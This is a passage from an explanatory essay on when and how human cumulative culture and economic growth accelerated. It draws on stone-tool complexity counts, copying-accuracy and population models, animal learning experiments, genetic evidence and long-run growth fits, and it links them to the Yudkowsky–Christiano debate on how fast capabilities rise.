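| Nyabusosi, Uganda | 1.8 million | 7 |
| Boxgrove, England (Acheulean) | 500,000 | 9 |
| Sujala, Finland (long, narrow blades) | 10,000 | 19 |

Until 1.8 million years ago, hominin sequences had 2 to 4 steps, well within the baselines. From then until about 600,000 years ago they had 4 to 7, overlapping the baselines and slightly exceeding them. After that they had 5 to 18, according to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). Paige and Perreault concluded that hominins were relying on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago, because the sequences were significantly more complex than the baselines only after that date.

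This may be earlier than the split between Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens*, and the two species made tools of similar complexity. In Paige's thesis, six Neanderthal sequences had 9 to 13 steps, with a median of 10.5, and eleven *Homo sapiens* sequences from before the end of the Ice Age had 7 to 15, with a median of 10.

In the thesis, finished two years earlier, Paige used the same method and much of the same data but argued that hominins had passed the baselines by about 1.8 million years ago and were probably developing cumulative culture by then, because toolmakers at Nyabusosi used seven steps, one more than chimpanzees use to make termite probes. The choice between 1.8 million and 600,000 years ago therefore depends largely on whether the tools must exceed the highest baseline by just one step or by a clear margin.

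### Objections to the date

The most obvious objection to this date is that wood, hide and fibre rot. In Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*, the anthropologist Alex Mesoudi says that hominins might have made wooden structures, ropes or nets more than 600,000 years ago without leaving a trace. Paige and Perreault accept this. The earliest known wooden spears are roughly 400,000 to 500,000 years old and come from waterlogged ground in northern Europe, which preserved them. Key thinks that spears probably go back much further, because the shoulder of *Homo erectus* was already suited to throwing. Older evidence could only push the date back, so 600,000 years ago is best read as the latest date for the start of cumulative culture.

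Other problems could bias the count in either direction. Each step counts once, no matter how hard it is or how often the maker repeats it. Paige cites research suggesting that modern people need spoken instruction and over a hundred hours of practice to make hand-axes like those from Boxgrove, yet these hand-axes score only nine. A chimpanzee's termite probe scores six, and few chimpanzees master the whole technique of making and using one. Debris at a site may also come from many generations, and if archaeologists treat it as the work of one group, they may credit that group with a longer sequence than any toolmaker there knew.

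The sample has gaps too. Paige and Perreault (2023) say in *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years* that they have no sites from Asia, South America or West Africa. They also warn that archaeologists tend to write about the most advanced tools at a site and neglect the crude ones. Only 12 of the 56 sequences in Paige's thesis are older than about 770,000 years, so an early group with an unusually complex method could easily have escaped notice.

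Still, Paige and Perreault's study improves on much of the earlier evidence because it measured complexity. *Complexity and technological evolution* argues that researchers often claim human technology grows more complex when they have shown only that people invent more things, or that new inventions build on old ones. Neither finding shows that the inventions have become more complex. The rise that Paige and Perreault measured, from 2 steps to 18 or 19, is too large for small counting errors to explain.

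### What accurate copying makes possible

A group benefits from an 18-step method only if it can pass the method on. In 2012, the biologists Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland argued that small improvements in copying could be enough to turn traditions that die out into a culture that accumulates.

In the simplest version of this idea, each person teaches one other, forming a chain. Suppose each pupil copies a skill correctly with probability *p*. The first failure comes at the *n*th copy with probability *p*ⁿ⁻¹(1 − *p*), and *n* averages 1/(1 − *p*). Halving the failure rate therefore doubles the chain's expected length, which is why the chain in the earlier example was twice as long at 95 per cent as at 90. The last column of the table assumes that one pupil in 20 finds an improvement.

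| Chance of a correct copy | Expected length of the chain | Improvements before the skill is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.1 |
| 80% | 5 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 20 | 1 |
| 99% | 100 | 5 |

When copying is 90 per cent accurate, a skill usually disappears before anyone improves it. At 99 per cent, people improve it about five times before it disappears. In Lewis and Laland's full model, groups could also invent new skills, modify old ones and combine them. Copying accuracy affected accumulation more than any of these did, and inventing entirely new skills had little effect.

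Longer methods need more accurate copying. If a pupil gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, the chance of copying the whole method correctly is 89 per cent with 6 steps (0.98⁶) but only 70 per cent with 18. If each pupil then teaches the next, the first faulty copy comes, on average, at about the ninth pupil with 6 steps and about the third with 18. To pass on the 18-step method as reliably as the 6-step one, pupils would have to get each step right 99.3 per cent of the time.

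The simple chain makes several assumptions that may not hold in real groups. It assumes that each teacher has only one pupil. If each person who knows a skill teaches two others, the number who know it tends to grow whenever *p* is above 50 per cent, so a tradition can survive much poorer copying. Its survival then also depends on the size of the population. The chain also treats every failed copy as a total loss, but a pupil who misses one step may work it out alone or learn it from someone else, and a few mistakes turn out to be improvements. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about* accepts that some traditions need accurate copying but adds that others may persist for different reasons.

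Copying a skill accurately also takes time. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* models a culture in which each generation has more to learn than the last, and finds that the growing time needed to learn it all limits how much the culture can accumulate. Accurate copying alone also preserves a skill without improving it, which may explain why hand-axes changed so little for so long.

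Researchers have tested some of this by having people make paper aeroplanes, baskets or hand-axes in chains, with each person learning from those before them. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reports that designs are more likely to improve along the chain when people can teach or talk to one another, as the model predicts. It also reports that people can improve a design without understanding why it works, and that copying the most successful solutions can be enough to improve it.

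*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* describes a more elaborate simulation, in which brain size and learning from others evolve together. It produced something close to a threshold. When most individuals in the starting population already learned from others, cumulative culture evolved under a wide range of conditions once copying accuracy exceeded 85 per cent. When they started out learning alone, which is more realistic according to the paper, accuracy had to be nearly perfect. The paper also notes that its assumptions may exaggerate this difficulty.

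### Can other animals accumulate knowledge?

In the best-known experiment on this question, in 2012, Lewis Dean and colleagues gave groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and young children a puzzle box with three stages. Sliding a door gave a small reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further, to a better reward, and turning a dial let it slide further still, to the best one. Each stage built on the one before, so a group could accumulate solutions.

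After more than 30 hours with the box, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage and four others had reached the second. No capuchin reached the third. The children had two and a half hours, and in five of the eight groups at least two children solved all three stages. They often told or showed each other what to do, copied each other and gave away some of their rewards, and the children who received more of this help got further. The chimpanzees and capuchins did almost none of this. But a box designed by people may suit children better, and the children, like those in the tests by Herrmann and colleagues, had grown up among adults who teach.

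Two 2024 studies tested whether animals can learn from others what they fail to invent themselves. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) gave two groups totalling 66 chimpanzees a box that released peanuts. To open it, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open and put the ball in. None of them worked this out in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned to use the box.

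*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* reports a similar result in insects. A bee had to push one tab out of the way before it could turn a second and reach sugar water. Without a demonstrator, untrained bees failed even after many days with the box. The researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily rewarding the first step. About a third of the untrained bees that spent time with a demonstrator learned both steps without that reward.

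These results count against the claim that only humans can learn what they could not have invented. They do not show cumulative culture, because people supplied the invention and no animal improved on it. However, *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make* reports that four chimpanzees failed to learn to make and use sharp stone flakes under six kinds of instruction. Four animals are too few to show what the species can do, but hominins had this skill by 3.3 million years ago.

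Some animals improve on what they learn. When an experienced homing pigeon flies with an inexperienced partner, and that partner later flies with a new one, the route gets straighter over successive pairings. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* describes simulated birds that did the same without sophisticated communication or thought. Whether this counts as cumulative culture depends on the definition. Paige distinguishes a basic kind, in which learners pass on improvements, from an extended kind, in which groups also build up long sequences of steps, develop different traditions and combine them. Pigeons have the basic kind, but only humans clearly have the extended kind.

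In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024), Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argue that human culture stands out because it has no apparent limit on what people can add. They conclude that accurate copying and cumulative change, which researchers had treated as the difference, also occur in other species. A pigeon's route can't improve once it is straight, but a stone point can become the tip of a spear, which requires a shaft and glue, and better glue may require control of fire. They suggest that this open-endedness depends on the ability to break a goal into smaller goals and arrange them in long sequences.

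Their view fits the animal experiments well, but open-endedness is hard to identify in the past. Someone watching Acheulean toolmakers for a million years might reasonably have concluded that their culture had reached its limit. The best evidence from stone tools is probably the combination of separate methods. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank* describes hand-axes from Jaljulia in Israel that makers had also treated like prepared cores, striking a planned flake from them. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* gives more weight to hafting, or attaching stone to a handle, because it requires preparing several parts and is very hard to learn just by watching. Both kinds of evidence come from the late Acheulean or soon afterwards, reasonably close to Paige and Perreault's date.

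### A threshold or a gradual rise

In the thesis, Paige tested directly for a change of pace by recording each time the longest known toolmaking sequence got longer and estimating when these increases became more frequent. The most likely dates fell between 740,000 and 40,000 years ago. When Paige allowed for errors in dating and counting, the range extended back to 2.7 million years ago. When Paige also reduced the number of recent sites to match the scarcity of old ones, the range covered almost the entire record, although dates in the last million years remained the most likely. The test assumed a single switch from a slow rate to a fast one, so it could not have detected a gradual acceleration.

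A broader list of inventions shows a similar pattern. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (Colagè and d'Errico, 2025) dates the first well-established appearance of 103 practices, including toolmaking methods, glue, burial, pigments and fishing. Only 18 appeared more than 600,000 years ago, less than one per 100,000 years. Another 33 appeared between 600,000 and 100,000 years ago, or nearly seven per 100,000 years, and 52 in the last 100,000. The list exaggerates the increase, because recent objects are more likely to survive and because it divides art and ornaments into many separate entries. It gives no reason to treat 600,000 years ago as the one decisive turning point.

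For each practice, Colagè and d'Errico also estimated the simplest kind of teaching needed to keep it going, using specialists' advice and studies of how people learn such crafts today. They concluded that hominins could explain things to one another by at least 600,000 years ago, perhaps with a mixture of gestures and words, and that the period from 200,000 to 100,000 years ago was crucial for modern language. These conclusions depend on judgements about what teaching each craft needs, and modern people may find a craft harder or easier to learn than its inventors did.

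The record therefore fits a gradual rise that became steeper better than it fits a single threshold, though the early evidence is too thin to exclude one. The two are easy to confuse because, in the copying model, steady improvement in copying produces a much faster rise in how long skills last. This helps Christiano's case, since culture could rise steeply without an equally sudden change in the brain. But the rise was steep only compared with what came before. In Paige's data, the typical toolmaking sequence had 5 steps before about 770,000 years ago and 10 between then and the end of the Ice Age.

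## Homo sapiens before farming

*Homo sapiens* hunted and gathered for about 290,000 years, or some 11,600 generations, before anyone farmed. For most of that time, human brains were already about the size they are today, so brain size did not hold back progress.

What we can infer about speed depends on what people lacked before farming. If they lacked some final improvement to the brain, a small gain in individual ability may have set off everything that followed. If they lacked a large enough population, contact between groups or a suitable climate, their brains had already been good enough for a very long time.

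### The age of the species

The oldest fossils that most researchers assign to *Homo sapiens* come from Jebel Irhoud, a site in Morocco that miners uncovered in 1960. Researchers first thought the fossils were African Neanderthals about 40,000 years old. A later attempt to date one of the teeth gave an age of 160,000 years.

The current date comes from *The age of the hominin fossils from Jebel Irhoud, Morocco* (Richter, Grün and colleagues, 2017), which dated flint tools heated by fire. Natural radiation slowly stores energy in flint, and strong heat releases it. Dividing the energy stored since the fire by the amount the flint gains each year therefore gives the time since the fire. Six flints from the layer containing the fossils gave ages between 295,000 and 378,000 years, with a weighted average of 315,000 ± 34,000. The team also recalculated the age of the tooth and got 286,000 ± 32,000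 years. The earlier estimate had used sediment from an uncertain position in the cave to work out the yearly radiation, whereas the team measured it directly with 47 dosimeters placed in the deposits.

In *New fossils from Jebel Irhoud, Morocco and the pan-African origin*, Hublin, Ben-Ncer and colleagues (2017) found that the fossils had faces almost indistinguishable from those of people today, but long, low braincases. They concluded that evolution over the last 300,000 years mainly changed the braincase, probably along with genes that affect how the brain develops and connects. In their view, any sharp anatomical line between modern and earlier members of the species only reflects gaps in the fossil record. The 300,000-year figure is therefore the age of the oldest fossils that researchers agree to include in the species, and it need not mark any particular event.

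The lineage that led to *Homo sapiens* is much older than the species. Genetic estimates put the last common ancestor of *Homo sapiens*, Neanderthals and the Denisovans, an Asian sister group of the Neanderthals, at 765,000 to 550,000 years ago. *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage* (Hublin, Lefèvre and colleagues, 2026) describes jaws, teeth and vertebrae from Casablanca that may come from close to that split. The sediment around them recorded a reversal of the Earth's magnetic field, which dates them to about 773,000 years ago. Other methods gave ages between roughly 390,000 and 590,000 years, but the researchers argue that these are too low, partly because the teeth contain so much uranium. They think the bones probably belonged to a late form of *Homo erectus*, so Jebel Irhoud remains the oldest known site of *Homo sapiens*.

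### Sudden change or slow build-up

Archaeologists use the term "behavioural modernity" for a set of habits seen in recent hunter-gatherers, such as making art and ornaments, trading over long distances and working bone as well as stone. They disagree about whether these habits appeared together. According to *Regional patterns of diachronic technological change in the Howiesons Poort*, Richard Klein favours a sudden origin in Africa about 50,000 to 40,000 years ago, while Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks favour a gradual one that began 200,000 to 150,000 years ago.

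The case for a sudden change depends on what people regularly left behind. A passage in an MIT OpenCourseWare handout argues that only remains from the last 40,000 years routinely imply the inventiveness and social life of historical hunter-gatherers, and that earlier people were less able hunters and gatherers. By its standard, evidence of earlier art must include "relatively large numbers of highly patterned objects" from undisturbed layers. This is reasonable, since the scratches on a single stone could be accidental, or the stone could have slipped down from a younger layer.

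In *The revolution that wasn't*, McBrearty and Brooks (2000) replied that archaeologists had focused too much on Europe. *Homo sapiens* arrived there late and brought many of these habits along, so the habits seem to appear there all at once. In Africa, McBrearty and Brooks found small blades, bone tools, specialised hunting, long-distance trade and pigments tens of thousands of years earlier, at sites far apart in space and time.

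The table lists some of the African finds. *Earliest Stone-Tipped Projectiles from the Ethiopian Rift Date to >279,000 Years Ago* covers the two from Ethiopia, and *Earliest Known Use of Marine Resources by Neanderthals* gives the date for shellfish. The date for the beads comes from *Climate Change, Genetics or Human Choice* (Teske, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2007), and the other dates come from *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language*.

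| Find | Place | Years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Stone-tipped projectiles | Ethiopian Rift | over 279,000 |
| Shellfish gathering | Pinnacle Point, South Africa | 164,000 |
| Skulls carefully stripped of flesh | Herto, Ethiopia | 154,000 |
| Ochre pigments and pierced shells | several sites | about 100,000 |
| Engraved plaques | Blombos Cave, South Africa | about 80,000 |
| Shell beads | south coast of South Africa | about 75,000 |
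| Stone hardened with fire | Pinnacle Point | at least 72,000 |

The plaques and beads come close to meeting the stricter standard, because several plaques have geometric designs and pierced shells have been found at more than one site. These finds make it hard to argue that symbolic behaviour began only 50,000 years ago. It may still have become much more common then, but people could have made ornaments more often without a new kind of brain.

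Long sequences from single sites also count against a sudden change. At Panga ya Saidi, a cave in Kenya, *78,000-year-old record of Middle and Later Stone Age innovation* reports no radical change around 60,000 to 50,000 years ago. New kinds of tools and ornaments came and went, and people kept using the old prepared-core methods alongside newer ones. Toolmaking also changed at different times in different places. *Longstanding behavioural stability in West Africa extends to the Middle Pleistocene* notes that some people at Mieso in Ethiopia were still making Acheulean tools about 60,000 years after others in eastern Africa had moved on to later methods. In a 2023 review of the evidence, the archaeologists Eleanor Scerri and Manuel Will also rejected the idea of a cognitive revolution, according to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Revisiting the Dawn of Human Cognition with Eleanor Scerri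 Manuel Will*.

Evidence from Neanderthals also weakens the sudden account. Neanderthals gathered shellfish in Spain about 150,000 years ago, and *Organization of residential space, site function variability, and seasonality of activities* reports that they made hafted tools and eagle-talon ornaments and buried their dead in broadly the same period as the African innovations. If these behaviours depended on a mutation found only in *Homo sapiens*, Neanderthals should not have shown them.

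*Homo sapiens* spread out of Africa about 70,000 years ago, and every other hominin had disappeared by about 40,000 years ago. Klein's view draws attention to these events, which a slow build-up explains less easily. But better stone tools do not seem to have started the expansion. Discover Magazine's *Stone Tools Question the Evolution of Ancient Human Culture and Technology* describes a study of the amount of cutting edge that toolmakers got from their stone over 50,000 years. The large gains came after *Homo sapiens* had first moved into Eurasia.

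### A late change in the brain

Klein (1995) admitted that his explanation was hard to test, because he proposed a change in how the brain was organised, and skulls preserve very little evidence of that. The rounding of the braincase described earlier overlaps with the disputed period but was gradual, so any evidence for a sudden change would have to come from genes.

In 2002 a gene called FOXP2 seemed to supply the genetic change Klein had proposed. People with a damaged copy have severe speech problems, and the human version of its protein differs from the chimpanzee version in two places. Stanford Magazine's *Red All Over* reported the discovery as support for Klein. Researchers then found the same two changes in Neanderthals, and wider surveys of living people showed no sign of recent selection on the gene.

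Researchers have since turned to the differences between *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals, whose proteins differ in surprisingly few places. *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications* (Tajima, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 61 changes that all or nearly all living people share and that earlier hominins lacked. Researchers have concentrated on genes including TKTL1 and NOVA1.

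The TKTL1 protein differs by a single amino acid between modern humans and Neanderthals. In 2022 Anneline Pinson and colleagues compared the two versions in animals and in brain organoids. The modern version produced more progenitor cells, and the team suggested that it helped enlarge the frontal lobe.

A few living people carry the Neanderthal version of this gene, so its effects can be checked directly. Molz, Lana Alberro and colleagues searched the genes of about 450,000 people in UK Biobank and found 62 carriers (*Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults*, 2025). Sixteen were men, who have only one copy of the gene and so had no modern version to compensate. Five unrelated carriers had brain scans, and the area and thickness of their frontal lobes mostly fell within the middle half of the range for 2,145 similar people. Four of the nine male carriers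 in a comparison of education had a degree.

Five scans are too few to rule out a small effect, and scans don't show how many neurons a brain has. Volunteers for medical research are also better educated than average, so the degrees are weaker evidence. But the organoid experiments had suggested a large effect, which should have been visible. Molz and colleagues also checked 37 other positions where researchers had believed that everyone alive carries the modern version, and found people with the old version at 17 of them.

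NOVA1 is a better candidate because Tajima and colleagues found the modern version in all but six of 650,058 human sequences. Its protein helps control how neurons edit the instructions they copy from other genes. When the team gave mice the modern version, the animals' brains grew to the normal size, but both pups and adults made different calls. This is only weak evidence that the gene affected human language. *Unraveling Human Brain Development and Evolution Using Organoid Models* reports that organoids with the old version grew more slowly in one study, but a second group used different stem cells and did not see the reported effects.

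The genetic data also suggest that the NOVA1 change spread too slowly to have caused a revolution. Tajima and colleagues estimate that it gave carriers an advantage of 0.082 per cent, and their figures imply an effective population of about 11,600. The formula used earlier, 2 ln(*N*)/*s*, then gives a time to fixation of about 22,800 generations, or 570,000 years, which is nearly the whole time since the split from Neanderthals. The variant would have needed an advantage of nearly 5 per cent, almost 60 times the estimate, to sweep through the population in 10,000 years. The estimate is uncertain, but an error of that size is unlikely. People all over the world also share the variant, which suggests it had spread widely before their populations separated.

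A genetic explanation could still be right if it involved many small changes. Moriano and Boeckx (2020), in *Modern human changes in regulatory regions implicated in cortical development*, identified 212 genes for which modern humans have changes in nearby DNA that controls the genes' activity and is active while the cortex is forming. But many small changes would raise ability gradually, and culture may have caused some of them. *Culture, genes, and the human revolution* discusses whether genetic changes caused cultural innovation or followed from it. For example, once people depended on speech, selection would have favoured those who found it easier to learn.

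If one late mutation had started human progress, individual ability would be its main driver, and Yudkowsky would have a clear example of his claim that a small addition to a brain can transform what it achieves. Even then, the mutation would not have been enough. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* points out that if the modern brain dates to 40,000 years ago, the tens of thousands of years of very slow progress that followed still need explaining.

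### Too few people, too little contact

The copying model described earlier follows a single chain of teachers and pupils. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich published a model in which the size of the group matters. Everyone in a group of *N* people tries to copy its most skilled member. The typical pupil falls short by an amount α, but results vary, with a spread β, and now and then a pupil does better than the teacher. That pupil becomes the next generation's model. Average skill then changes in each generation by

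−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

A larger group has more pupils, so one of them is more likely to surpass the teacher. Skill rises only if the group size *N* exceeds e^(α/β − 0.577). Below that size it declines, even though everyone copies the best person available. Skills that are harder to learn have a higher ratio of α to β, so they need a larger group to improve.

| Difficulty of the skill (α/β) | Smallest group that can maintain it |
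|---|---|
| 6 | 230 |
| 7 | 620 |
| 8 | 1,700 |
| 9 | 4,600 |
| 10 | 12,400 |

Henrich's main example was Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia at the end of the Ice Age, and its few thousand inhabitants had no contact with anyone else until Europeans arrived. By then they had one of the simplest sets of tools ever recorded. Their ancestors had made bone tools and caught fish, but both practices disappeared from the archaeological record several thousand years after the island was cut off. Henrich argued that the population had become too small to keep its harder skills. In the table, a group of 4,000 can keep a skill of difficulty 8 but slowly loses one of difficulty 9.

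Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas extended the model in 2009 to many small groups that exchange members. More migration between groups had much the same effect as more people. They calculated from genetic estimates of past populations that sub-Saharan Africa was about as densely populated 100,000 years ago as Europe was 45,000 years ago. Ornaments and other signs of modern behaviour become more common in each region at around those dates, so differences in population could explain the timing without any change in the brain.

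Contact between groups might also explain why innovations appeared and disappeared. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* describes a model in which groups combine their inventions when they meet, and rare migration can produce bursts of culture that later fade.

In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected to this whole approach because the models assume everyone can find and copy the best expert, whereas children in small societies learn much of what they know from their parents. Children who copy their parents don't benefit from an expert toolmaker on the other side of the island. Vaesen and colleagues also thought the Tasmanian evidence was weak. A people can give up fishing because seals and wallabies provide more food for the effort, which is a change of diet rather than the loss of an ability they needed.

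The definition of complexity also matters. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) rebuilt the models using the economist Herbert Simon's definition, in which a complex thing has many interdependent parts, so improving one part of a tool can make another work less well. Population had much less influence under this definition, but they found no evidence that could settle which definition suits prehistoric technology.

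Tests on real societies have given mixed results. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) compared 40 groups of farmers and herders and found that larger populations had more tools and more complex ones. But *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* notes that population may predict tools better among food producers than among hunter-gatherers, and everyone before farming was a hunter-gatherer. There are also no reliable figures for Ice Age populations, and *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition* calls much of what researchers believe about these populations speculative.

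If Henrich's explanation is right, people with modern brains can make no progress or even lose knowledge for thousands of years because there are too few of them. This supports Hanson's view that knowledge grows in the largest group able to share it. Individual ability still matters, though. In Henrich's formula, better learners have a lower ratio of α to β, and the smallest group that can maintain its knowledge grows exponentially with that ratio. Reducing the ratio by 11 per cent, from 9 to 8, has the same effect as multiplying the population by 2.7.

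### The Ice Age climate

Perhaps people could not have farmed any earlier. In *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001) argued that the climate of the last Ice Age ruled out farming. The air was dry and contained little carbon dioxide, which plants need to grow. The climate also changed too quickly for a community to domesticate a plant and learn to depend on it, which takes many generations.

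The climate became warmer and much steadier about 11,600 years ago. People in some regions began to rely more heavily on plants almost at once, while others did so much later, and several populations developed farming independently. Richerson and colleagues think that once the climate had changed, farming was almost unavoidable in the long run, because groups that got more food from their land could outnumber and displace their neighbours.

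The independent origins of farming are good evidence for the climate explanation. People in the Americas and the Near East had been apart for thousands of years, so a new gene or invention could not have passed between them, but a change in climate affected them all. The independent origins also imply that the ability needed for farming was already widespread by the end of the Ice Age.

Climate may also have influenced earlier innovation. Ziegler, Simon and colleagues (2013), in *Development of Middle Stone Age innovation linked to rapid climate change*, found that bursts of new technology in South Africa coincided with rapid shifts towards wetter conditions. Wetter land could have supported more people, so this finding also fits Henrich's explanation. It also shows that an unstable climate did not prevent all progress, even if it prevented farming.

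If climate alone delayed farming, we can learn almost nothing from the long wait about how much individual ability contributes to progress, because people might have been able to farm 200,000 years earlier if the climate had allowed it. But they had one earlier chance, between about 130,000 and 115,000 years ago, when the world was roughly as warm as it is today. *Homo sapiens* already had a brain of modern size by then, but nobody is known to have farmed during that period.

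Something other than climate must therefore have changed between that warm period and the present one. Richerson and Boyd, in *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene*, propose that the capacity for cumulative culture evolved over several hundred thousand years and that complex societies came only afterwards. If so, people in the earlier warm period may have had less capacity for culture, or the same capacity but less knowledge of plants, food storage and toolmaking. The rounder braincase developed during the same interval, so a change in the brain is one possible explanation. But people also had 100,000 years, or 4,000 generations, to learn from one another, and the archaeological record does not distinguish between the two explanations.

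## From farming to industry

Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) puts the world's population at about 4 million when farming began and 5 million 5,000 years later. Between 1960 and 1990, the population grew from 3 billion to 5.3 billion. Output has grown even faster than population over the last two centuries, because people have also become richer.

Economists describe this acceleration in two ways. Hanson sees a few long periods of steady growth, separated by jumps to a faster rate. Kremer and others see one continuous acceleration, in which a larger population or economy always grows faster. Forecasters who accept Hanson's view need to ask whether AI will cause another jump. If Kremer's view is right, growth should have kept speeding up anyway, and AI may only be the way this happens.

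### Hanson's growth modes

In his 1998 paper on long-term growth, Hanson fitted three exponential curves to estimates of world output over the last two million years. He calls each period of steady growth a mode, and he joined the curves with a formula that lets each transition between modes be sharp or gradual. For comparison, he added the growth of the largest animal brains, though he warned that brain size is not a kind of output.

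| Mode | Time to double | Began to dominate | Doublings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million years ago | about 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | over 9.2 |

Each mode is between about 140 and 250 times faster than the one before. According to Hanson, a new mode starts as a small sector inside the old economy and grows at its own pace until it dominates. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took around a century to double. He suggested that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology.

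The 6.3-year doubling time for industry was a projection. World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and he thought the economy was halfway through a slow transition. By his formula, growth in 2020 should have been midway between the farming and industrial rates, or a doubling every 12.5 years. Output actually took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

The comparison is slightly unfair because Hanson's data came from DeLong (1998), who "somewhat arbitrarily" added an extra fourfold increase in output per person since 1800 to account for new kinds of goods. The same adjustment would shorten the recent doubling time from 19 years to about 16, so growth was still slower than the formula implies.

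Hanson also tried adding four exponential curves. This fitted almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent instead of 1.7, and gave industry a doubling time of 15 years. But it needed an extra mode, with a doubling time of 58 years, that he found hard to interpret.

### More people, more ideas

Kremer's model, which has no separate modes, assumes that technology limits how many people the land can feed and that more people come up with more inventions.

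Suppose output is *Y* = *Ap*^α, where *A* is the level of technology, *p* is population and α is less than 1, because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the last. Income per person is then *Ap*^(α−1). When income rises above subsistence, population grows until income falls back. In percentage terms, population therefore grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. If landowners' share of output is a third, α is two thirds and population grows three times as fast as technology.

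Kremer then assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Everyone can use an invention once it exists, so technology grows at a rate *gp*, where *g* is the research productivity of one person. Combining the two assumptions gives

growth rate of population = *gp*/(1 − α)

A population twice as large therefore grows twice as fast in percentage terms. Kremer also compared societies that had no technological contact with one another, and found that those that started with larger populations later had faster technological change and population growth. This test is useful because it doesn't depend on the shape of a single population curve over time. But there were very few such societies, and they differed in many ways besides population.

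### Why the equation reaches infinity

Writing *c* for the constant *g*/(1 − α), the equation becomes d*p*/d*t* = *cp*². Dividing both sides by *p*² shows that 1/*p* falls at a steady rate:

1/*p* = 1/*p*₀ − *ct*

It reaches zero, and population becomes infinite, at time 1/(*cp*₀). This happens in a finite time because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, and the infinite series adds up to 2,000 years. In exponential growth every doubling takes equally long, so population stays finite at any given time.

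The doubling times can add up to a finite total even if population growth isn't proportional to the square of population. Kremer considered a version of the model in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. The growth rate then rises with roughly the two-thirds power of population, so each doubling takes about 63 per cent as long as the one before.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation of this kind to two thousand years of population estimates and got an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. The real population in 2026 is about 8 billion. An infinite result means some assumption must fail before that date. Here the failed assumption was that population adjusts at once to what technology can support, when in fact there is a limit to how fast people can have children.

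### Carter and the overtaking of genes

The physicist Brandon Carter (2011), in *Hominid evolution*, worked out roughly when this limit should apply. He wrote the equation as d*N*/d*t* = *N*²/*T*, where *N* is population, and estimated *T* at 240 billion years. Under this equation, population would become infinite after a time *T*/*N*, which is 240,000 years for a million people, 240 years for a billion and 40 years for the 6 billion alive in 2000. For 10 billion people it is 24 years, or about one generation. Population can hardly multiply faster than that, so Carter concluded that this phase of growth had to end about now.

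Carter also tried to explain the value of *T*. In a small population, a useful mutation takes less time to appear as the number of people rises, because every birth is another chance for it to occur. He estimated the fastest pace that natural selection could normally sustain and got the same kind of formula, with *T* equal to the length of a generation multiplied by the information in the genome. Twenty years times 10 billion bits is 200 billion years, close to the figure he got from population.

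Carter thought there was a reason for this. While brains were improving, hominins became better at inventing things, so the *T* for technology fell. It stopped falling when technology began to improve faster than genes. He dated this change to the origin of *Homo sapiens* a few hundred thousand years ago. From then on, groups with better techniques spread whatever genes they happened to have, which outweighed selection for larger brains.

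This would answer Yudkowsky's question to Christiano about when culture overtook genetic evolution. But the argument requires brains to have grown about as fast as selection allows, and Carter admits he can't explain why they would have. Fossils suggest they grew more slowly, since brain growth had long plateaus and very weak selection is enough to explain it. The two values of *T* also match only to the nearest power of ten, so the match may be a coincidence.

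### Roodman's fit

Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) is the most careful attempt to fit a single accelerating curve. He modelled world output instead of population, and added a slow constant decay and random shocks, so that a plague or a run of bad harvests could change the later path of output. In his preferred version, which starts in 10,000 BC, the growth rate rises with output to the power 0.55, give or take 0.05, so each doubling takes about 68 per cent as long as the one before.

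When he ran the fitted model forward thousands of times from its starting point in 10,000 BC, the real figures mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated ones. The model's median projection is that output becomes infinite in 2047, with a standard error of eight years. Under the model, the chance that this never happens is about 1 in 10⁶⁹, but that figure doesn't account for the possibility that the equation is wrong.

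Roodman did not expect infinite output. He listed several things the equation omits, including the time investment takes, how people change their plans in unusual conditions, and the limited flow of usable energy from the sun and the Earth's interior. When he added a natural resource that production uses up, the simulated economy accelerated as before and then collapsed to nothing. He took the predicted infinity as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and could speed up greatly or collapse.

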